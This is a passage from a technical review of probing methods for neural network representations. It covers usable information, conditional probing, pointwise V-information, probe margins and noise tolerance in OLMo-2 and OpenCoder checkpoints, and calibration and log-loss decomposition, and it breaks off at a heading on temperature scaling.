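*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) makes the amount of data part of the definition. It treats the probe as an agent that updates its prior beliefs on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the agent's expected log loss without the representation minus its expected log loss with the representation, both measured after those N examples. It is essentially the loss-data curve subtracted from a baseline that also has to be learned.

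Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because an agent can have false beliefs about what the representation means. Suppose an agent expects two coins to match two thirds of the time, but the coins are independent. If it sees the first coin, it predicts the second with an average loss of 1.085 bits. Without seeing the first coin, it would give heads and tails equal probabilities and lose 1 bit. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, while the ordinary mutual information is zero.

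As N grows, Bayesian mutual information converges to usable information for the agent's family of predictors. If that family includes the true distribution, the limit is the mutual information.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted usable information about part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish as the training data grew from one example to a whole corpus. In English, the language model ALBERT made more information available than BERT or RoBERTa. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data increased. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the label. For English dependency labels, the three language models had negative values when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted their high-dimensional vectors, while fastText had positive values even then.

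Flat Pareto frontiers for part-of-speech tagging had led Pimentel and others to call for harder tasks. These curves show that even tagging is hard enough to separate representations when there are few examples.

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to codelength and surplus description length because it converges as the dataset grows. But surplus description length also stays bounded if its target is suitably chosen, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest. Convergence also helps little with saturated probes, because the limit is nearly the same for every layer and only the early part of each curve can separate the layers.

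### How accuracy limits usable information

Log loss cannot be negative, so usable information cannot exceed the label entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. A probe with nearly perfect accuracy already guarantees most of that bit. Take a probe with error rate e, keep its predicted labels, and replace its confidence with a constant 1 − e. Each correct prediction then costs −log₂(1 − e) bits and each error costs −log₂ e. The average is the binary entropy of the error rate:

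H₂(e) = −(1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂ e.

If the predictive family contains the constant-confidence predictor, usable information is at least 1 − H₂(e), where H₂(e) is the binary entropy of the error rate e. This entropy is 0.081 bits at an error rate of 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%.

There is also an upper limit. When a two-class probe is wrong, it has given the correct label a probability below 50%, so each error costs more than 1 bit. If e is the lowest error rate in the family, the log loss is therefore at least e, and

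1 − H₂(e) ≤ I_V(h → Z) ≤ 1 − e.

For balanced labels, this gives the following ranges:

| Lowest error rate | Accuracy | H₂(e), bits | Usable information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 to 0.900 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.286 | 0.714 to 0.950 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 to 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.989 to 0.999 |

Any two layers with at least 99% accuracy thus differ by at most 0.081 bits. Comparing the remaining losses as a ratio doesn't help much, because binary entropy falls by only a factor of seven when the error rate falls by a factor of ten, from 1% to 0.1%.

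Such small differences are also hard to distinguish from estimation error. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) tests datasets for unwanted shortcuts by measuring usable information. It treats values below 0.01 bits as zero, since an estimate can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. That tolerance is nearly as large as the loss of a constant-confidence probe with 99.9% accuracy.

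With K classes, the constant-confidence predictor can divide the remaining probability equally among the other labels, which gives a loss of H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1). For 45 tags and an error rate of 1%, the loss is 0.135 bits.

The lower limit does not strictly apply to linear probes, because their confidence increases with distance from the decision boundary. If a few examples lie far on the wrong side, the loss can be higher than H₂(e). Two layers with the same linear-probe accuracy can therefore differ in usable information, depending on how far their errors lie from the boundary.

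This difference disappears once a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, because multiplying its weights and offset by a large enough number makes the loss as small as desired. Suppose the closest examples are at a distance of 1 from the boundary in one layer and 0.001 in another. A weight vector of length 5 keeps the loss below 0.01 bits in the first layer, and one of length 5,000 does the same in the second. Both layers have 1 bit of linearly usable information, although the gap between the classes is 1,000 times narrower in the second. The gap affects the result only if the researcher limits the size of the weights.

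### Skewed labels and smaller families

Usable information is more helpful when accuracy is high because one label is common. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) probed fastText and BERT for grammatical attributes such as tense and number in 36 languages. In Latin, accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, about the same as always choosing the most common value would have given, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the probes found anything.

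They show this by reporting normalised mutual information, which is the estimated mutual information divided by the label entropy. It is 0 if the representation does not help and 1 if the representation removes all uncertainty about the label. For Latin it was roughly zero. Normalising also makes it easier to compare attributes with different numbers of values.

The correction can be large even at 99% accuracy. If a property holds for 1% of inputs, the label entropy is 0.081 bits. A probe that always answers "no" has 99% accuracy but provides no information. Another probe that finds half of the positive cases and raises no false alarms has 99.5% accuracy. With well-chosen probabilities, its log loss is 0.045 bits, so it provides 44% of the available information. A perfect probe provides 100% but is only half a percentage point more accurate. This advantage comes from the skewed labels. On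 a balanced task, normalisation changes nothing because the label entropy is already 1 bit.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also restricted the family by letting the probe use only a few dimensions of each vector. Their probe fits a normal distribution to the vectors for each value of an attribute, so it can score any subset of dimensions without retraining. They added dimensions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the log loss on held-out data.

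With the probe restricted to two dimensions, normalised mutual information averaged 0.306 for fastText, about twice the figure for BERT. With 50 dimensions, the difference was 0.053. Most attributes needed about 10 dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, so the gap between fastText and BERT came mainly from restricting the probe, not from measuring information instead of accuracy.

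Smaller probe families can also help separate layers when accuracy is saturated, but the ranking may then depend on the restriction. A layer that spreads a property over many dimensions will do badly if the probe can use only two, even if a full linear probe predicts the property perfectly. Hewitt and colleagues regard the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. On this view, a researcher should have a reason for the restriction beyond the fact that it separates the layers.

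### Measuring what a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the scores. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing, and show that it can mislead when the two representations contain different information about the property. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and the word alone determines the part of speech in 90% of cases and gives no clue in the other 10%. If a layer encodes the part of speech only in that 10%, a probe on the word extracts 0.9 bits of information and a probe on the layer extracts 0.1. The difference is −0.8 bits, even though the layer contains all the information that the word lacks.

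Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline vector B joined to the layer's vector h, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their log losses estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h).

In the example this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 bits. The true value cannot be negative, because the first probe can ignore h. In theory, the control-function gain of Pimentel and colleagues equals a conditional mutual information, but they estimate it with a form of baselined probing.

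Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using the embedding layer as the baseline. They predicted coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities and the sentiment of whole sentences. Scores are in bits:

| Task | Baselined: layer 1 | Baselined: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
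| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the probe also receives the embeddings, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for coarse tags and from 0.04 to 0.01 bits for fine tags. This bears on the question that Hewitt and Liang left open with selectivity. Much of the first layer's lead comes from information about the word itself, which is harder to read from the second layer. The first layer still adds slightly more information beyond the word, whereas the second layer had higher selectivity.

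However, a difference of 0.01 bits is too small to interpret. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional score is lower than its baselined score. The true conditional score cannot be lower, because adding the embeddings cannot make the best probe worse, so the gap must come from estimation error.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested the twelve layers of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Baselined probing showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings declined, while the rest persisted much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

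Unlike baselined probing, conditional probing can change the ranking of layers by log loss, because the baseline supplies information that each layer lacks. It also has a ceiling, since a layer cannot reduce the loss by more than the baseline's own loss. If combining the baseline with any one layer gives almost perfect predictions, every layer comes close to that maximum. Conditional probing can then show that the layers contribute something beyond the baseline, but not which contributes more.

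The most a layer can add also depends on the data. When Garg moved the transformers that pool simulated studies to noisier data, the conditional gain of a linear probe, measured in R², fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain, which comes from adding the full input instead of the representation, fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

A similar comparison helps interpret high accuracy in published probes. Othello-GPT is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs to the other player's colour. Garg trained classifiers that used which player had placed each disc but did not calculate the flips. They reached 81% accuracy at labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, while a published linear probe on the model's activations reached 99%. The probe therefore did find information about the flips. By contrast, in two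 datasets of true and false statements comparing numbers, classifiers that were given only short fragments of the text reached 97 to 99%, so a saturated probe on those datasets shows little about the model.

Zhang and colleagues look for shortcuts in datasets by conditioning on suspect features of a text. In SNLI, the words shared by the two sentences provide 0.289 of the 0.969 bits of information that a language model can use. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, a set of offensive words provides 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits.

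### Usable information for single examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information (PVI) to measure how much the input helps with one example. If g is the predictor trained without an input and g′ the one trained with it, then

PVI(h → z) = −log₂ g[∅](z) + log₂ g′[h](z),

where ∅ stands for no input. Averaging over held-out examples gives the estimate of usable information. With balanced labels, a correct prediction at 99% confidence has a PVI of 0.99 bits, and an incorrect one at 99% has a PVI of −5.64. Negative values mean that the label frequencies alone would have given a better prediction for that example.

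Low PVI values can indicate labelling errors. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality, "Cynthia chewed." has a PVI of −3.5 bits because it is labelled "ungrammatical". Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled.

They also report that predictions start to be wrong when PVI falls to about 0.5 bits in SNLI, CoLA and a third dataset, MultiNLI. This threshold does not apply to every task. With two equally common labels, the prediction changes when the correct label's probability crosses 50%, where the PVI is zero. With three equally common labels, the prediction can be wrong only if the correct label's probability is at most 50%, which corresponds to a PVI of at most 0.58 bits.

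For saturated probes, PVI shows which examples account for the remaining loss. One error at 99% confidence adds as much loss as about 460 correct predictions at the same confidence, so a comparison between two layers can depend on a handful of examples. A researcher can check whether those examples are labeled correctly. PVI values may depend on the model, though. Across four models, correlations between PVI estimates were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

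Average PVI can also be used to compare groups of examples. A group's average shows how difficult the group is for a probe trained on the whole dataset, so it is not the usable information for that group alone.

### Comparing representations with each other

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applies usable information to the text of online product listings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses it to compare layers of neural networks.

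One of their methods, stitching, trains a simple map from a layer of one network to a layer of another and feeds the result through the rest of the second network. If the log loss is higher than with the second network's own activations, the increase measures the information about the label that is in the second layer but that this family of maps cannot extract from the first. They then repeat the test in the other direction, because one layer may contain all the useful information in the other without the reverse being true.

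Their other method replaces the label with the activations. It measures the share of variance in one layer's activations that a map from the other layer can explain. It again does this in both directions and takes the lower value. They tested three families of maps, which were approximate rotations and reflections, the same with uniform scaling, and all linear maps with an offset.

Across 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers, larger families always gave higher similarity, so two layers can seem different to a restricted observer and nearly identical to a more flexible one. In fully connected networks, the score with rotation and scaling closely matched two standard similarity measures, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91), and matched a third, SVCCA, less well (R² = 0.65).

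Reconstructing activations requires much more information than predicting one of two classes, so it can reveal differences between layers that saturated probe accuracy does not. Almudévar and Ortega found many pairs of layers that supported almost the same classification accuracy but could not be reconstructed well from each other. This shows that the layers differ, but not which of them encodes a particular property better.

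Almudévar and Ortega's stitching score has the same weakness as probe accuracy, because they compute it as a ratio of accuracies instead of a difference in log loss. In theory, two layers that are equivalent for the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 are also equivalent for its 20 broader categories, but a few highly similar pairs scored lower on them. They attribute this to training noise, which affects the ratio more when accuracies are close to saturation.

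## Margin and tolerance to noise

Usable information reaches its maximum as soon as a linear probe with unrestricted weights can separate two classes, however narrow the gap between them. The margin measures the width of that gap and has no upper limit, so it can keep changing after accuracy has reached 100%. But because the margin is a distance, a value of 3 may mean something quite different in one layer than in another.

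### The signed margin and the logit

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a score w·h + b, called the logit, from the activation vector h. It predicts "yes" when the logit is positive. If y is 1 for examples labelled "yes" and −1 for the others, the signed margin of an example is

m = y(w·h + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This is the distance from the example to the probe's decision boundary, with a minus sign if the example lies on the wrong side. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A "yes" example at (3, 4) has a logit of 20 and a margin of 4. Doubling the weights and the offset raises the logit to 40, but the boundary stays where it was and the margin is still 4.

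The logit also depends on how long the probe trains. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyse gradient descent on log loss with no penalty on the weights. If a linear boundary can separate the training data, they prove that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that puts every training example on the correct side with a logit of magnitude at least 1, and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The weights and the logits therefore grow without limit. The direction of the weights very slowly approaches the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the smallest margin approaches its maximum only at a rate of 1/ln t.

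A one-dimensional example shows that the logit is a poor measure of the gap. If all the "yes" examples are at γ and all the "no" examples are at −γ, then after t training steps with a learning rate of η, the logits are about ln(ηγ²t) in size. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, that is 4.6 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after 10,000. Widening the gap tenfold adds 4.6 to the logit, and so does training for a hundred times as many steps. Dividing the logit's size by ‖w‖ gives exactly γ, whatever the number of steps.

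With real activations, the direction of w also changes during training, so the margin still depends somewhat on when training stops. It depends on the optimiser too. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam lack gradient descent's tendency toward the max-margin direction. Treating the offset as one more weight changes the solution slightly, because training then keeps the offset small as well.

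### Log loss under a weight limit

A limit on the weights makes log loss depend on the margin. If ‖w‖ can be at most B, an example at margin m has a logit of at most Bm, and its log loss is then

log₂(1 + exp(−Bm)).

With B = 2, the loss is 0.183 bits at a margin of 1 and 0.0036 bits at a margin of 3. Two layers with these margins would both have 100% accuracy, but their losses would differ by a factor of 51. If the limit B is too loose, both losses are close to zero. With B = 10, the loss is already below 0.0001 bits at a margin of 1.

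A weight-limited loss depends on the units of the activations, as the margin does. If a layer's activations all become three times as large, every margin triples, and with B = 2 a loss of 0.183 bits falls to 0.0036 bits, even though the layer encodes the property in the same way.

The limit B also affects where the boundary lies. When B is very small, log loss is almost linear in the logit, and the best direction runs from one class mean to the other. As B grows, the direction moves towards the max-margin one, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that gradient descent without a limit settles on a direction if and only if the weight-limited solutions do as B increases, and that the two directions are the same. A very weak penalty and very long training therefore lead to the same boundary,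 but a strong penalty can give a different boundary and different margins on the same activations.

### From margins to noise tolerance

Another way to use the margin is to test how much random noise in the activations a trained probe can tolerate. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Only the noise component along w can move an example across the boundary, and that component also has standard deviation s, however many dimensions the layer has. An example with margin m is therefore classified correctly with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expected accuracy is the average of Φ(m/s) over the examples.

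Critical noise is the value of s at which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. With equal margins and a threshold of 60%, we need Φ(m/s) = 0.6, so m/s = 0.253 and

critical noise ≈ 3.95m.

If the margins vary, the threshold determines which examples matter most. The table compares a layer where every margin is 1 with a layer where half the margins are 0.1 and half are 1.9:

| Accuracy threshold | Critical noise, all margins 1 | Critical noise, margins 0.1 and 1.9 |
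|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.95 | 3.84 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 60%, the two layers tolerate almost the same amount of noise. The noise is large compared with most margins, and Φ is nearly linear near zero, so critical noise is roughly four times the average margin. At 90%, the second layer tolerates less than a sixth as much noise as the first, because half of its examples are close to the boundary. A low threshold can therefore hide the small margins that a researcher may be looking for.

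Reblitz-Richardson argues that noise tolerance reflects both the margin and redundancy, where many directions carry the same property. For a linear probe, redundancy affects tolerance to this kind of noise only by changing the margin. If one coordinate is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the margin is 1. If four coordinates carry the same value and the probe weights them equally, the margin is 2. If the probe uses only one of the four, the margin is still 1, so the other three don't make the probe more tolerant to noise.

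### Critical noise during OLMo-2's training

Reblitz-Richardson proposed critical noise, under the name "fragility", for the OLMo-2 1B checkpoints where the accuracy of the moral-wording probe had saturated. The probe separates sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on each layer for 50 epochs with Adam and no weight decay, then added noise to the test activations at seven levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before. A layer's critical noise is the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 60%, or 100 if accuracy never fell that low.

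The raw results seem to show a large change after accuracy had levelled off:

| Training step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Most of this change comes from activation scale. The root mean square (RMS) of the activations rises from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. If an early and a late layer both had margins of 3 times their own RMS, their raw margins would be 0.39 and 3.0, and their critical noise would be 1.5 and 11.8. The late layer would look nearly eight times as robust, even though both layers separate the classes equally well relative to activation size.

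Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled each layer to an RMS of 1 at every checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test. Mean critical noise was then nearly flat, with values of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers, which before rescaling had been 14.7 at step 10,000 and 7.1 at step 36,000, stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, the late, middle and early layers were no longer in the same order.

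The critical noise can be 14 times the activations' RMS because the probe responds only to the noise along w. This noise level corresponds to an average margin of about 3.5 times the RMS.

After rescaling, critical noise no longer distinguishes the later checkpoints any better than accuracy does. Smaller changes in margin may have gone unnoticed because the noise levels are far apart. But the large decline that motivated the measure was not a decline in how well the classes were separated.

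Reblitz-Richardson still recommends raw critical noise for comparisons within a layer, including comparisons between checkpoints, arguing that scale is constant there. But the scale must have changed within layers during training, because rescaling removed the decline even though the averages cover the same 16 layers at every checkpoint. Dividing the raw values by the rescaled ones suggests that the scale fell roughly fourfold between steps 4,000 and 36,000.

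In the larger OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.3 to 6.2 between steps 353,000 and 1.4 million. This measurement has no rescaled version, so the rise could also be due to activation scale.

### Why activation scale changes

Activations usually grow with depth because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L contributions are independent random vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the sum has a length of about √L. To overwrite what is already there, a later layer must produce an output of similar length, which makes the growth faster.

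OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers that each add two outputs, so equal contributions would increase the scale by a factor of about 4 between the first layer and the last. The measured increase was about eightfold, which suggests that the later layers add larger outputs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that corrects for this growth by dividing the sum by the square root of the number of contributions, to keep the RMS roughly constant. Raw margins should be easier to compare across layers in a model like that.

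*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each block in a pre-norm transformer first normalises its input, so its output depends far more on the direction of the residual stream activations than on their size. The size of the noise relative to the activations is therefore a better guide to what the next block receives than its size in raw units. This argument applies less directly to OLMo-2, which normalises each block's output instead of its input.

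Activation scale also changes during training. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, ran 500 documents through successive checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 7B 0724. Activation norms tended to fall over pretraining, except in the final layer, where they levelled off. Norms were also smaller in earlier layers. Both patterns match the confound in OLMo-2, although Merrill was studying training stability and did not use probes.

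### Fine-tuning on different texts

Critical noise did separate three fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B after correction for scale. Reblitz-Richardson started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. One version trained on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. These were the original results on the raw scale:

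| Fine-tuning text | Peak probe accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 74.0% | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements | 75.0% | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 75.0% | 6.94 |

The model trained on moral statements was the least tolerant of noise. But its activations were about 10% smaller than the other two models', so Reblitz-Richardson reran the experiment and calculated critical noise directly from the margins, without a grid of noise levels. The raw values were 2.90 for the model trained on moral statements, and 4.11 and 4.63 for the others. After rescaling, they were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87. The rescaled difference between the models trained on fables and on moral statements was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.91.

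Rescaling appeared to reverse the order of the models on the original grid, where most layers were still above 60% accuracy at the highest noise level. When the margins were calculated directly, the order stayed the same after rescaling.

Reblitz-Richardson describes the effect as about three times smaller after rescaling, but the raw and rescaled effects are in different units. The model trained on moral statements was 34% below the average of the other two before rescaling and 24% below it afterwards. Scale therefore explains some of the difference, but less than the published comparison suggests.

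The remaining evidence is weak. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and it does not cover variation between fine-tuning runs, because the re-analysis had only one run per text. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 96 sentences, on which 74.0% and 75.0% differ by a single sentence, so the true accuracies may be further apart. They also come from the best layer in each model, whereas critical noise is averaged over all 16 layers, some of which may have differed in accuracy between the models.

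The probes in this comparison were equally accurate, but their accuracy was not at the ceiling. Even in the best layer, about a quarter of the test sentences were misclassified. The result is some evidence that margins can differ when accuracies look the same, but it does not show that critical noise can distinguish between representations on which probes are nearly perfect.

### Margins for Python constructs

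Wilam's probes for Python constructs are a more direct test because their accuracy was close to 100%. For each of 164 constructs, a linear probe read one layer of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B at the construct's first token. The probe separated prompts that used the construct from prompts where the same token appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. Wilam measured the signed distance of held-out prompts from the probe's decision boundary.

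The table gives the median accuracy and margin over the 164 constructs. The last two columns show how strongly the model's neurons responded to one construct, the for loop, first in raw units and then relative to each neuron's ordinary spread:

| Training tokens | Median accuracy | Median margin | Raw response to for | Standardised response to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 3.2 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
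| 4.19 billion | 99.8% | 13.8 | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 83.9 billion | 99.9% | 16.5 | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2.03 trillion | 99.9% | 14.8 | 96.0 | 251.5 |

At each trained checkpoint, probe accuracy was at least 99% for 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs, but the margin kept changing. It rose for 128 constructs between the first two trained checkpoints and fell for 149 between the last two. Changes this consistent are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the margin distinguishes checkpoints that accuracy does not.

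It is less clear what the changes mean. Wilam gives the margins "in the probe's own units" and does not report how the activations were scaled or how strongly the probes were regularised. If the probes used raw activations, smaller activations would have reduced the margins without making the constructs harder to separate.

Some evidence supports this explanation. A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), found that the raw response of the model's neurons shrank over training for 148 of 169 constructs. Wilam also notes that the margin starts to fall at about the point where the raw response starts to shrink.

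But the figures for the for loop fit this explanation poorly. Between 4 and 84 billion tokens, its raw response fell by 22% while the median margin rose by 20%. After that, the response fell by another 33% and the margin by only 10%. The standardised response matches the margin more closely, rising by 13% and then falling by 7%. We would expect this if the probes used standardised activations, or if shrinking activations were not the main influence on the margin.

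The comparison is only suggestive, since it sets one construct against a median over 164. The responses also come from neurons in the model's MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer), while the probes use the residual stream. The late fall in the margin could therefore come from activation scale, a real loss of separation, or both. Measuring the RMS of the residual stream at the same checkpoints and repeating the probes on rescaled activations would help settle this.

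If some separation was lost, this had no visible effect on the model's predictions. For 16 constructs, Wilam measured the model's loss at tokens that the grammar largely determines, such as the colon after a for statement. Between 84 billion tokens and the end of training, this loss was flat in 20 of 24 cases and rose in the other four.

Wilam prefers to replace the probe with a profile of individual neurons. For each of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons, the profile gives the average activation when the construct is in use minus the average when the same token plays another role. Each activation is first divided by the neuron's ordinary spread at that kind of position. The 5% of neurons with the highest values are called the construct's carriers.

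The carriers kept changing while probe accuracy was flat. At the start of the period after 84 billion tokens, 40% of a typical construct's carriers changed over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, beyond the change expected from redrawing the prompts. By the end of that period, this had fallen only to 30%. Removing the carriers harmed the model's predictions more than removing the same number of random neurons. The profile reveals changes that a saturated probe misses, but a change in which neurons respond does not mean the representation has become better or worse.

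### Controls for comparing margins

Rescaling each layer to the same RMS removes the largest confound, but it leaves differences in shape. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise of equal size in every direction affects such layers differently. Reblitz-Richardson suspects that this explains the remaining twofold ratio between late and early layers, and suggests whitening the activations, though without running that test. Whitening rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The margin then becomes

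y(w·h + b) / √(wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The denominator is the standard deviation of the activations along w.

Whitening can make the margin saturate, as accuracy does. If the covariance Σ used for whitening includes the difference between the classes and the labels are balanced, the average whitened margin is the correlation between the logit and the label, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose the class means are 5 within-class standard deviations from the boundary in one layer and 10 in another. The average whitened margins are then 0.98 and 0.995. If Σ covers only the variation within each class, they are 5 and 10.

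Whitening also needs many examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the researcher has to regularise it. Whitening also removes some differences that may be of interest. If a layer encodes a property perfectly but along a direction in which the activations barely vary, a little rounding or noise could erase the property, yet the whitened margin would be as large as in any other layer.

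Probes should be compared using the same weight penalty, optimiser and number of training steps. The researcher should choose these settings after rescaling the activations, because no one choice suits every activation scale.

The representations being compared should also have the same number of dimensions. If a property shifts every coordinate by the same amount relative to the RMS, the margin grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Width is usually the same across the layers of one transformer, but it often differs between models and between parts of the same model. OpenCoder's residual stream has 2,240 dimensions and each MLP block has 6,144 neurons, so the same shift per coordinate would give a margin 1.7 times as wide in the MLP block. Projecting the wider representation onto 2,240 random directions would remove this advantage on average.

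Margins should be measured on held-out examples, because a probe can have large margins on its training examples even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose 400 random activation vectors each have 4,096 independent coordinates and an RMS of 1, and their labels are random. A probe whose weights are the sum of the "yes" vectors minus the sum of the "no" vectors has an average margin of about √(4,096/400) = 3.2 on those 400 examples, but zero on new ones. Wilam's probes pass this check, since their held-out margins were close to zero when the labels were shuffled.

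## Calibration and log loss

Two probes with the same margins can give very different probabilities, because the probabilities also depend on how large the weights became during training. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For instance, 90% of the examples to which it gives a 90% probability of "yes" should be "yes". Calibration can vary a lot between layers with similar accuracy, but much of this variation comes from how the probe was fitted.

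### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted label, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf(b) is the average confidence. Here is an example with 1,000 predictions:

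| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 80% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 95–100% | 400 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.6 |

The calibration error is 4.1 percentage points. The probe is underconfident in the lower bins and overconfident in the top one. These errors nearly cancel, so average confidence (86.1%) is close to accuracy (87.0%).

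If every prediction is correct, the calibration error is 100% minus the average confidence. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 60% therefore has a calibration error of 40 points, while one that always gives it 99% has an error of 1 point.

Small samples inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated probe makes ten predictions at 90% confidence, the share correct will differ from 90% by 7 points on average. Small samples can also make a probe near the accuracy ceiling seem slightly underconfident. If a probe always has 99% confidence and makes no errors on 300 examples, its true accuracy could well be 99%.

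A low calibration error doesn't mean a probe is useful. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of an input that determines whether the probability of "yes" is 90% or 10%. A predictor that ignores this input and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it misses the 0.53 bits of information that the input gives about the answer.

The Brier score also penalises such a predictor. For a yes-or-no task, it is the average of (p − z)², where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and z is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The two perfectly accurate probes above have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.0001. An error at 99.9% confidence adds almost 1 to the sum of squares but about 10 bits to the sum of log losses, so a few confident errors affect the Brier score much less than the log loss. Some researchers add up the squared differences for both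 labels, which doubles the score.

### Splitting log loss in two

Let q be the probabilities that a probe outputs for an example, and let c be the true label frequencies among all examples that get the same output. The log loss is then

E[KL(c ‖ q)] + H(Z | q).

The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the refinement loss, which the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes as the loss from giving the same probability to examples with different labels. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that this is also the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, which replaces each output q with c.

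Raw log loss can rank two layers the wrong way round. Suppose probes on two layers have constant confidence on a balanced yes-or-no task:

| Layer | Accuracy | Confidence | Raw log loss (bits) | Recalibrated log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.141 |
| B | 97% | 97% | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Layer B has the lower raw loss only because the probe on A is overconfident.

The recalibrated loss still depends on the probe. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split it into the information that the probe discards when it reduces a representation to a few probabilities, and the uncertainty that would remain even with the full representation. Recalibration cannot recover the discarded information. But the recalibrated loss is the only part of the log loss that describes the information available from the representation, and subtracting it from the label entropy gives an estimate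 of usable information that excludes miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling

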